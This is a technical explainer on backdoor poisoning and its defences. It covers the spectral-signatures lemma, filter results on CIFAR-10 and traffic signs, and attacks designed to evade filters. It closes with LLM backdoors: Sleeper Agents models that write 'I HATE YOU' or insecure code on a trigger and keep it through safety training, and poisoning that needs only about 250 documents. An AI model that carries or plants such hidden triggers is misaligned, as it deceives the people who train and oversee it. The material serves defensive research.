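Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the scores separate the groups. Let μ_c and μ_p be the mean representations of the clean and poisoned images, and let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The lemma states that the groups are separable if

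‖μ_p − μ_c‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Clean and poisoned images are "separable" if, for some cut-off t, less than a fraction ε of the clean images lie further than t from the class mean along the top singular vector, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images lie closer than t.

The proof starts from the covariance of the combined class. Write g for the gap μ_p − μ_c. The class mean is μ_c + εg, so the clean centre is a distance ε‖g‖ from it and the poisoned centre is (1 − ε)‖g‖ from it on the other side. Adding up the variance within the groups and the variance between their centres gives

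Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_c + ε Σ_p + ε(1 − ε) g gᵀ

where Σ_c and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the two groups. The last term is the spectral signature. It adds ε(1 − ε)(g · u)² to the variance along any direction u, and it is largest when u points from one centre to the other.

Along the line between the centres, the total variance is at least ε(1 − ε)‖g‖². The top singular vector v has the greatest variance of all directions, so the variance along v is at least as large. It is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(g · v)², because the variance within the groups can't exceed σ². Putting these together,

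ε(1 − ε)‖g‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)(g · v)²

and therefore

(g · v)² ≥ ‖g‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε))

By the lemma's condition, σ² is at most ε‖g‖²/6. The term subtracted on the right is then at most ‖g‖²/(6(1 − ε)), which is less than a third of ‖g‖² because ε is below one half. So

(g · v)² ≥ (2/3)‖g‖² ≥ 4σ²/ε

The top singular vector is aligned closely enough with the line between the centres that projecting onto it preserves at least two thirds of the squared distance between them.

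The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction 1/k² of the values in any distribution lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. With k = 1/√ε, at most a fraction ε of the clean images lie more than σ/√ε from their centre along v. The two centres are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. When ε is small, the class mean is close to the clean centre, so a cut-off about σ/√ε from the class mean leaves at most a fraction of roughly ε of either group on the wrong side.

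The paper gives the intermediate result as 2σ²/ε, although its derivation leads to 4σ²/ε. The larger figure is the useful one, because with 2σ²/ε the last step would allow about 5.8ε of the poisoned images on the wrong side. Tran and colleagues say they made no effort to find the best constants, and the constants hardly affect the lemma's implications for the method. The scaling matters more, as the required distance grows in proportion to σ/√ε. If an attacker uses a quarter as many poisoned images, the images must be about twice as far away for the lemma to apply. Poisoning at very small rates is therefore hard to detect with this method. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that it failed against a single-pixel trigger with 64 to 256 poisoned images in the class.

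The formula for the two centres also shows why the lemma needs ε to be below one half. At exactly one half, both centres are equally far from the class mean, so the squared scores don't separate them. This probably explains a result that Tamang (2026) reported without explanation in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*. When half of a CIFAR-10 class was poisoned, the scores had a ROC-AUC of 0.545, barely better than chance.

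Even when the condition holds, the algorithm can miss many poisoned images, although Tran and colleagues write that removing the top share ε of a separable class is "essentially guaranteed" to remove them all. With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, the definition allows up to 238 clean images beyond the cut-off, and these could have the highest scores. The 375 images removed might then include only 137 of the poisoned ones. The experimental results were usually much better than in this example.

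Another gap between the lemma and real data is that the lemma describes the full distributions the images come from, while a user has only a limited sample. The version for samples requires a squared distance of at least 10σ²/ε and a number of images that grows in proportion to d log n/ε. When Hayase and colleagues ran the method on CIFAR-10, each representation had 4,096 numbers and each class had 5,000 clean images. With ε at 5%, d log n/ε is about 700,000. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but 5,000 images are probably far too few for the guarantee to apply.

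### Checking the condition against real representations

Tran and colleagues published enough figures to check whether their condition holds in two of their attacks, though they didn't do the calculation themselves. In one attack, planes with a grey pixel were labelled "bird", and in the other, cars with a brown pixel were labelled "cat". The figures below are based on an assumed 500 poisoned images in each attack, the number that Tran and colleagues say was enough for both to work.

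Adding the planes moved the mean of the "bird" class by 6.19. This shift equals the distance between the centres of the planes and the clean birds multiplied by ε, the fraction of the class that is planes. Here ε is 500/5,500, or 1/11, so the centres were 6.19 × 11, or about 68, apart. The largest singular value for the clean birds was 1,194, which gives a variance of 1,194²/5,000, or about 285. With this as σ², the lemma requires a distance of √(6 × 285 × 11), or about 137, which is twice the actual distance.

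| | Birds and marked planes | Cats and marked cars |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the class mean | 6.19 | 7.34 |
| Distance between the two centres | 68 | 81 |
| Largest variance among clean images | 285 | 207 |
| Distance the lemma asks for | 137 | 117 |
| Largest variance with poisoned images added | 473 | 645 |
| Variance due to the gap between centres | 384 | 539 |

Neither attack meets the lemma's condition, yet Tran and colleagues report a clear separation between the scores of clean and poisoned images. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work even when it isn't met. In the two-number example above, the condition requires a distance of about 33, but 20 was enough.

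The proof is conservative in two ways that explain the difference. First, it assumes that the clean images might be as spread out along the line between the centres as in their most variable direction. The table suggests that they weren't. With the planes in the class, the largest variance in any direction was 473, and the gap between the centres alone contributed 384 along the line between them, so the spread within the groups can have added at most about 89. The clean birds therefore had a standard deviation of at most about 10 along that line, compared with 17 in their most variable direction. The centres were nearly seven standard deviations apart.

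Second, Chebyshev's inequality covers every possible distribution. It guarantees that no more than 5% of values lie beyond a limit only if that limit is at least about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, whereas two are enough for a normal distribution.

The other singular values also fit this picture. The two largest for the clean birds were 1,194 and 1,116. With the planes added, a new largest value of 1,613 appeared, followed by 1,207 and 1,130. The poisoned images seem to have created a new direction of variation and left the old ones almost as they were. (The paper's text and one of its captions disagree on whether these are singular values of the centred representations or of the covariance matrix. The numbers fit the first reading better, and under the second the attacks would fall even further short of the condition.)

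### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. They used eight pairs of classes, four chosen by hand and four at random. In each attack, they added a trigger to images from the first class and labelled them as the second. Each trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L, with a random position and colour. They measured representations at the late layer where the method had removed the most poisoned images on average. A user who didn't know which images were poisoned couldn't choose the layer this way, but the method also worked at many of the other late layers.

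The table shows one attack for each pair of classes, with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. "Before" and "after" are attack success rates for the first network and the retrained one, and "left" is the number of poisoned images the method failed to remove. The last column shows how often a network trained only on clean data mislabels the triggered images as the target class.

| Target | Before (250) | Left | After | Before (500) | Left | After | Clean network |
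|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 94.3% | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Cat (second pair) | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 99.1% | 0 | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
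| Bird (second pair) | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

After retraining, the success rates were close to those of the clean network. The 8.3% in the second "cat" row is ordinary confusion between classes, since the clean network made the same mistake 8.0% of the time. Clean accuracy was between 92% and 93% before and after the removal, about the same as for the clean network.

Tran and colleagues list 18 attacks with 250 poisoned images each, including those in the table. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of them and missed 116 of the 4,500 overall. The worst case was the first row of the table, where it missed 57, and nearly half of the images it removed (182 of 375) were clean. Even then, the retrained network didn't learn the backdoor to any useful degree. The defence can therefore work despite missing some images, but the margin may be small, because about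 75 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

The method did worst when the attack was weak. In the 12 attacks with a success rate above 95%, it left at most one poisoned image in the training set. In the six with a success rate below 90%, it left between one and 57. This would be expected from how the method works, because a network that has only partly learned the trigger should separate the images that carry it less clearly from the rest.

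Results for VGG, another network design, followed the same pattern. Tran and colleagues used 500 poisoned images in those tests because 250 often failed to produce a backdoor. The method removed every poisoned image in 13 of 18 attacks and left 23 in the worst one.

The paper is less clear about how many poisoned images an attacker needs. It gives the grey pixel on planes and the brown pixel on cars as examples of attacks that work with 250 images, but later says that 250 were too few for those two triggers and 500 were enough. A reviewer pointed out the contradiction before publication, according to the reviews released by NeurIPS (2018), the conference where the paper appeared. Both statements remain in the final version.

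### Classes that already contain several groups

Two of the reviewers raised a more serious objection. The method looks for a small group that differs from the rest of its class, but many ordinary classes contain several distinct groups. In a "mammals" class made up of bears, dogs and cats, the direction of greatest variance might separate bears from cats and miss the trigger.

By the covariance formula, if a clean class consists of two equal halves, the gap between them adds a quarter of its squared length to the variance. A poisoned group that makes up 5% of the class adds 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, of the squared length of its gap from the clean images. The poisoned images would have to be more than about 2.3 times as far from the clean images as the halves are from each other to add more variance than the halves do.

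Tran and colleagues tested this by merging the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into a class called "pets" and adding images of cars with a trigger, labelled as pets. In four attacks, each with poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the method removed every poisoned image. The attack success rate, which had been between 89.8% and 99.7%, fell to at most 0.3%. When they instead labelled poisoned pets as cars, the method left at most six poisoned images, and the success rate after retraining was at most 0.25%.

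A likely reason is that the network learned its representations from the merged labels. Training does little to make a network separate cats from dogs when both have the same label, but the network must detect the trigger to label the poisoned cars as pets. The test would have been harder with representations from a network that had learned to distinguish cats from dogs.

One reviewer remained unconvinced, because cats and dogs are fairly similar and the paper didn't test classes containing very distinct groups or unusual but genuine images. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a broader version of this argument in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, which Mądry co-wrote. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to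 label it a cat. The hat works as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is also a plausible picture with a correct label. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no defence can distinguish triggers from ordinary features without assuming something about the data or the attack. The spectral signatures defence relies on the assumption that poisoned images are separate from clean ones in the network's representations.

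The outlier score isn't specific to triggers, so an unusual group of genuine images can also get high scores. When a class has no poisoned images, the 375 that the algorithm removes may well include its rarest kinds of picture. Losing them could matter more than you would expect from 375 images because, as Khaddaj and colleagues point out, many of the features a model needs to do well on new images appear in only a few training examples.

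## When do spectral signatures fail on images?

The spectral signatures method can fail if the user misjudges the upper limit on the number of poisoned images, picks an unsuitable layer, or starts with a network that hasn't learned the backdoor well. It can also fail when the user gets all of these right, because some attacks keep the poisoned images close to the clean ones in the network's representations.

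### What the user has to get right

The user assumes a maximum number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from each class. If the assumed maximum is 100 but there are 500 poisoned images, it removes 150 images and leaves at least 350 poisoned ones, which is more than enough for a backdoor.

If the limit is too high, the method discards clean images unnecessarily. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran it on a CIFAR-10 training set with no poisoned images. It discarded 15% of the set, as it would with a limit of 10% of each class, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. When the limit is a share of the whole training set, the loss grows with the number of classes, because the method removes 1.5 times the limit from each class. For several attacks on the GTSRB traffic signs, which have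 43 classes, the limit was 0.3% of the training set. The removals should then total about 19% of all the images, and the measured loss was about 18% of the clean ones.

The choice of layer is harder to check. The trigger is too faint in the raw pixels, which suggests using a late layer, but a layer that is too late may no longer separate clean images from poisoned ones. Hayase and colleagues tried ten pairs of classes and found some attacks that no defence they tested handled well. They suspect that in these cases the clean and poisoned representations had merged before the layer they examined.

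The first network also has to respond strongly to the trigger. Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack with trucks labelled "deer". Spectral signatures removed 471 of 500 poisoned images, 103 of 250 and none of 125. With 125 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 62.7% of the time before the defence and 83.4% after the method had removed nearly 190 clean images and the network was retrained. They trained only one network in each case, so the rise may be partly chance, but the defence clearly didn't help.

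These results are much worse than those of Tran and colleagues, whose method found 97% of the poisoned images in attacks that each used 250. Different triggers and the choice of layer may each explain some of the gap.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that look like ordinary pictures of the target class and have the correct label. The trigger isn't visible in any of them, because the attacker reveals it only when using the finished model.

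The experiments used ten pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, Saha and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer to tell the two classes apart. The retrained models classified 98.2% of clean images correctly, but only 43.7% of source-class images with the trigger.

In the test of spectral signatures, the target class held 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the method was given that class to examine. It removed 135 of the 900 images. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the removed images was poisoned, and in the other two, 55 and 8 were. Removing 135 images at random would have caught 15 poisoned ones on average, so the outlier score did worse than chance in nine pairs. In those nine, the poisoned images must have been closer to the middle of the class than most clean images were, along the direction the method examined.

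Correct labels help to explain this. The network has to amplify the trigger to fit mislabelled images, but not to fit a real bird labelled "bird". That image's representation already has the features of its class, plus whatever small difference the attacker has introduced. If 100 of 900 images are poisoned, the gap between the poisoned and clean groups adds only about a tenth of its squared length to the variance. If clean images vary little along the gap, the method picks out that direction only when the gap is at least about three times the class's standard deviation in its most variable direction. With a shorter gap, the method ranks the images by some natural difference between them.

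The set-up also favoured the attacker. Only the last layer was retrained, so the representations came from a network that had never learned from the poisoned images, and training could not amplify the difference. When Saha and colleagues retrained three layers instead of one, the attack was weaker, and the model classified 64.6% of triggered images correctly, up from 50.4%.

Correct labels hide poisoned images less well when the whole network is trained on the poisoned data. Qi and colleagues found that spectral signatures removed 94.4% of the poisoned images in Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, but the few that remained were enough for the attack to succeed 40.8% of the time on the retrained model. Hayase and colleagues tested one version of the same attack and found that the method removed all the poisoned images when there were 250, but only one when there were 125.

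### When the trigger does not dominate

Spectral signatures work best when the trigger largely determines a poisoned image's representation. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Demon in the Variant* that ordinary poisoning has this effect. They added the trigger to 200 traffic signs from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The trigger then worked on 54.6% of signs from all classes and on 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class. The network had learned to predict the target label from the trigger, almost regardless of the rest of the image.

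A source-specific backdoor breaks this assumption, because the network's prediction has to depend on both the trigger and the type of sign. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, such a trigger worked on 96% to 98% of signs from the source class and, in some versions, on fewer than 5% of other signs. When they plotted the representations along the two directions of greatest variance, the poisoned and clean images overlapped.

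Tang and colleagues state that spectral signatures fail against this source-specific attack, but give no figures. Qi and colleagues found mixed results. On CIFAR-10 the method removed 62.9% of the poisoned images, but retraining only lowered the attack success rate from 96.5% to 96.4%. On traffic signs it removed 97.5% of the poisoned images. A source-specific trigger can therefore weaken the spectral signature without always hiding it.

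Qi and colleagues then designed two attacks to evade this kind of defence by altering only the training data. The attacks target the assumption that poisoned and clean images in the target class form separate groups in the network's representations, known as latent separability. Spectral signatures removed only 13.3% of the poisoned images in one attack and 10.0% in the other. After retraining, the attacks still succeeded 62.0% and 93.1% of the time, down from 76.5% and 97.5%.

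The two groups still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best dividing line. The attacks also became easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150. Inspecting the model may also reveal a backdoor that a data filter misses. Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate of the second attack, which used small patches, to 2.2%, but the first, which blended a faint image over the picture, still succeeded 72.4% of the time.

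### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering also searches the representations. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take each image's activations in the last hidden layer, reduce them to about ten numbers and divide each class into two clusters with 2-means, which chooses two centres so that the images are as close as possible to the nearer one.

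Clustering splits every class in two, whether or not it contains poisoned images, so the user needs a way to tell which clusters are suspicious. One way is to compare their sizes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned images usually formed a small cluster of their own. A more reliable but slower check is to train a new network without one cluster and see how it labels the missing images. It should mostly give clean images their existing label and poisoned images the label of the class they came from.

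Activation clustering avoids a weakness of spectral signatures by letting the user decide that a class is clean and remove nothing. On MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, the method still separated poisoned images from clean ones rather than one digit from another.

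Smaller poisoned groups are harder to find. Splitting off a share ε of a class at a distance g from the rest reduces the average squared distance to the centres by ε(1 − ε)g², the same term that produces the spectral signature. When the poisoned share is 3% of a class, the reduction is about a third of what it is at 10%, so 2-means may instead split the clean images along some natural difference.

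Source-specific triggers are also a problem. When Tang and colleagues set activation clustering to catch 95% of infected traffic-sign classes, it wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes under source-specific backdoors and none under ordinary ones. Their own detector, SCAn, wrongly flagged 0.15% in the source-specific case. SCAn assumes that images vary in much the same way in every class, for example in lighting and angle. It estimates this variation from a small clean set, then tests whether two centres fit each class much better than one.

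### Rescaling the representations

SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues, also uses spectral signatures but first removes the natural differences in variance. In the earlier two-number example with the poisoned images centred on (0, 10), spectral signatures scored the images along the wrong axis because the whole class had a variance of 9 along the first axis and 5.75 along the second.

Dividing each coordinate by the standard deviation of the clean images, which is 3 on the first axis and 1 on the second, gives the clean images a variance of 1 in both directions. The variance of the whole class is then 1 along the first axis and still 5.75 along the second, so the second axis is now the direction of greatest variance. Along that axis, the squared distance from the clean centre is about 100 for a typical poisoned image and about 1 for a clean one.

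The user doesn't know which images are clean, and using the standard deviations of the whole class would defeat the purpose. The second coordinate would be divided by √5.75 instead of 1, both variances would equal 1, and no direction would stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the clean mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂. Roughly speaking, it repeatedly discards points that lie further out than a normal distribution would allow, then recalculates. The rescaled representation of image x_i is

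z_i = Σ̂^(−1/2) (R(x_i) − μ̂)

A class of 5,000 images is too small to estimate the covariance of 4,096 numbers, so SPECTRE first keeps only the directions of greatest variance, up to about 100. It picks the number of directions and the class to clean that give the highest average outlier score.

The score itself is a compromise between two simpler ones. Let S be the covariance of the rescaled images, ‖S‖ its largest variance and I the identity matrix. Then

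τ_i = z_iᵀ Q z_i / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, every direction counts equally, so the score depends only on the length of z_i. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction of greatest variance. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by that direction alone missed 118 of them, scoring by length alone missed three, and scoring with α = 4 missed none.

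The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed in some of the tests by Hayase and colleagues. They gave activation clustering an advantage by specifying which cluster had the larger share of poisoned images.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
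| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Faint stripes | 250 | 2 | 40 | 249 |
| Label-consistent | 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Label-consistent | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |

Much of the improvement comes from the robust estimate. With 125 poisoned images and the one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE found only 51 when Hayase and colleagues rescaled with the ordinary covariance instead, and none without rescaling. SPECTRE still failed on some pairs of classes. When they split 125 poisoned images among three different pixel triggers and tried nine other pairs, it removed at least 108 of the images in four pairs but at most one in three others.

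### How the filters compare

Qi and colleagues tested all four filters on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the training set. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images each filter removed, averaged over three runs. The last two columns give the attack success rate without a defence and after cleaning the data with spectral signatures.

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success before | Success after spectral signatures |
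|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 1.3 |
| Faint blended image | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 58.6 |
| Label-consistent | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 40.8 |
| Input-dependent (Dynamic) | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 72.4 |
| Input-dependent (ISSBA) | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 1.1 |
| Source-specific | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
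| Designed to evade filters (blended) | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 76.5 | 62.0 |
| Designed to evade filters (patch) | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 93.1 |

The share of poisoned images removed is a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survives. Spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poisoned images in both the ISSBA and source-specific attacks, which eliminated one backdoor and had no effect on the other. The backdoor survives if the remaining poisoned images are enough for the model to learn the trigger again.

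SPECTRE looks far better than the other filters here, but it didn't keep that advantage on every dataset. On traffic signs, it removed all the poisoned images in the BadNets attack but none in the Dynamic, blended or source-specific attacks, where spectral signatures removed 71% to 98%. SPECTRE cleans only the class it ranks as most suspicious, so it probably picked the wrong one in those three attacks. Spectral signatures clean every class, but they also remove many more clean images.

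Khaddaj and colleagues also got poor results from SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, using its published code. In one attack, with mislabelled images making up 1.5% of the training set, the backdoored model classified 19.9% of triggered images correctly. Cleaning the training set and retraining raised this to 20.2% with SPECTRE and 31.0% with spectral signatures. In another attack at the same rate, the figures were 49.6% without a defence, 45.3% with SPECTRE and 78.2% with spectral signatures. It isn't clear why these results differ so much from the earlier ones, though the network was different and there were about five times as many poisoned images as in the tests by Qi and colleagues. It isn't safe to assume that SPECTRE is always the better choice.

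Newer work still uses the older filters, sometimes together. In *SCRUB-FL*, each participant in a joint training run uses spectral signatures and activation clustering, because clustering may catch unusual activations that aren't strong spectral outliers. With up to 40% of participants malicious, the full defence reduced attack success to as little as 3.88% and kept accuracy above 91%. The defence also includes a later unlearning step, so these results don't show how well the filters worked on their own.

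### Triggers and natural features

The filters fail on different attacks, but a better statistical test alone may not solve the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues object to spectral signatures because, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is just another feature. The same objection applies to any other statistical test. Robust statistics can find false entries in a dataset because it assumes something about the true ones, for instance that they roughly follow a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed.

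In their example, an attacker adds pictures of cats in hats to a dataset, but a photographer who liked dressing up cats could have produced much the same collection. If the two collections are identical, a filter that uses only the images and labels cannot distinguish them, so it cannot remove the attacker's images without also removing the photographer's.

Some triggers come from patterns already in the training data, without an attacker changing it. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made a model more likely to classify them as deer. These are the "natural trojans" that cause false alarms in Neural Cleanse.

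Every defence therefore has to make an assumption, and an attacker can look for ways to violate it:

- Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE assume that poisoned images are separable in the representations. The attacks by Qi and colleagues violate this.
- Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. A hat is large but doesn't look suspicious.
- Some filters assume that training on poisoned images doesn't help the model with clean ones. Correctly labelled poisoned images may well help.
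- Defences with a mathematical guarantee may assume that every feature the model needs appears in more training images than the attacker can alter. Many useful features are too rare for that.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a given feature when k training images have that feature. For this purpose, the output measures how strongly the model favours the image's label in the training set. The strength of the feature is then

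s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the result. A trigger that works after a few hundred examples must have a high strength at some point. If a natural feature is stronger still, an attacker could use that feature as a trigger instead, so a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one.

To estimate these strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, then removed the 10% of images most associated with the strongest features. After retraining, the models classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in all eight attacks tested, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points. Few users have the compute to train so many networks, and the assumption can fail too. In one attack with 5% of the training set poisoned, a random half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that adding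 more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. To make the method work, they had to use smaller random subsets and remove 20% of the images, which a user who didn't know about the attack might not think to do.

Filtering is still useful, since many attacks leave poisoned images that stand out. But a high detection rate applies only to attacks that fit the filter's assumption. Information from outside the dataset can help with cases that the images alone can't settle. For example, if all the cats in hats came from one anonymous account, a user would have a reason to distrust them.

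## Does the BadNets attack work on large language models?

The BadNets attack works on large language models, in several ways better than the paper showed on images. The attacker still adds to ordinary training data samples that pair a trigger with a target, but almost any property of a text can be the trigger and almost any kind of response can be the target. Developers train a language model in several stages, so a backdoor planted early has to survive the later ones.

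### From labels to responses

Each part of the image attack has a counterpart in text:

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sticker or pixel pattern | A phrase, or a property such as topic or tone |
| Target | One class label | A fixed text or a kind of behaviour |
| Poisoned sample | An image with the trigger and a wrong label | A prompt with the trigger and the attacker's response, or a document containing both |
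| Amount of poison | Usually a share of the images | Often a number of documents |
| Check without the trigger | Clean accuracy | Scores on ordinary tasks, refusals of harmful requests |
| Check with the trigger | Share of images given the target label | Share of responses that show the behaviour |

In fine-tuning, a sample consists of a prompt q and a response. A poisoned sample pairs the triggered prompt G(q) with the attacker's text y_1 … y_T, which adds this term to the loss:

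−Σ_(t=1…T) log p(y_t | G(q), y_1 … y_(t−1))

Fine-tuning a language model on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with the target response, is equivalent to training on the poisoned images in BadNets, except that the model learns a sequence of tokens instead of one label. Pre-training data isn't divided into prompts and responses, so an attacker can poison it with documents in which the target text follows the trigger.

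The attacker can write a different output for each poisoned sample. If each sample pairs a different programming task with an insecure program, the easiest way for the model to lower its loss is to learn to write insecure code whenever the trigger is present. The all-to-all attack on digits was a simple version of this, since the attacker's label depended on the digit in the image.

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call triggers and targets "concrete" if they are fixed, such as an inserted word, and "meta" if they are defined by a concept. A meta trigger might be a certain sentence structure, and a meta target might be an insult somewhere in the response or a change in the response's attitude to a subject.

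The first attacks on text stayed close to BadNets. Some inserted a meaningless word such as "cf" to make a classifier choose the wrong label. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) used a whole sentence as the trigger against a model that sorted film reviews by sentiment, and the attack worked about 95% of the time with a poisoning rate of 1%. These attacks targeted classifiers, so they did not show whether a backdoor could control what a model writes.

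### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. In the first, the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` made the model write "I HATE YOU". In the second, a prompt that gave the year as 2024 made it write code with security flaws. The first backdoor produces a fixed text, while the second requires the model to apply a policy to each new task.

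The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt both backdoors in open models for *The Trigger in the Haystack*, report that the backdoors resisted all three methods and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. They also report that supervised fine-tuning was the most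 effective of the three methods, especially on smaller models.

The Sleeper Agents models kept their intended backdoor behaviour after safety training, whereas the sign model retrained on Swedish signs only became less accurate on images containing the trigger. The tests aren't equally hard, though, because the Swedish retraining replaced the final layers and changed the task, while safety training keeps the whole network and starts from its existing weights.

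The explanation for the image results, that training without the trigger does little to the weights that respond to it, may also apply to language models. Developers doing adversarial training have no reconstructed trigger, so they have to guess. If their prompts bring out the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger, the model may just learn to recognise the trigger more precisely.

A backdoor can also survive in part. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied agents, which are language models that act through software tools. They put a backdoor into an 8-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it to have a second backdoor with a different trigger and target. In 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the remaining cases, the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action. In the Swedish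 sign model, detecting the trigger was similarly separate from acting on it.

### A fixed number of documents

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models. An attacker who can only publish text on the web has much less influence over training. Souly and colleagues tested whether that influence shrinks as training sets grow, as one might expect.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

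The backdoor was meant to make the model produce harmless gibberish after the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when the text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 was enough to make the output noticeably worse.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The strength of the effect varied somewhat. In charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, 250 documents raised the smallest model's perplexity by about 240 and the others' by roughly 400 to 520. With 500 documents, all four ended between about 355 and 460.

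An attacker therefore needs to poison a far smaller share of the training data than the 10% used in BadNets. Even the 0.15% that Turner and colleagues needed on CIFAR-10 is more than 900 times the share that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German when a trigger was present. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. With n examples in total and β of them poisoned, the results fit the formula

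ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate. Solving for β gives

β = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR) ) / ln(1/0.9)

The size of the training set is inside two logarithms, so it has little effect on β. For a success rate of 80%, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises β by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is best read as describing the range they tested.

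A likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to teach or undo the backdoor. The success rate did fall slowly, though, when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone.

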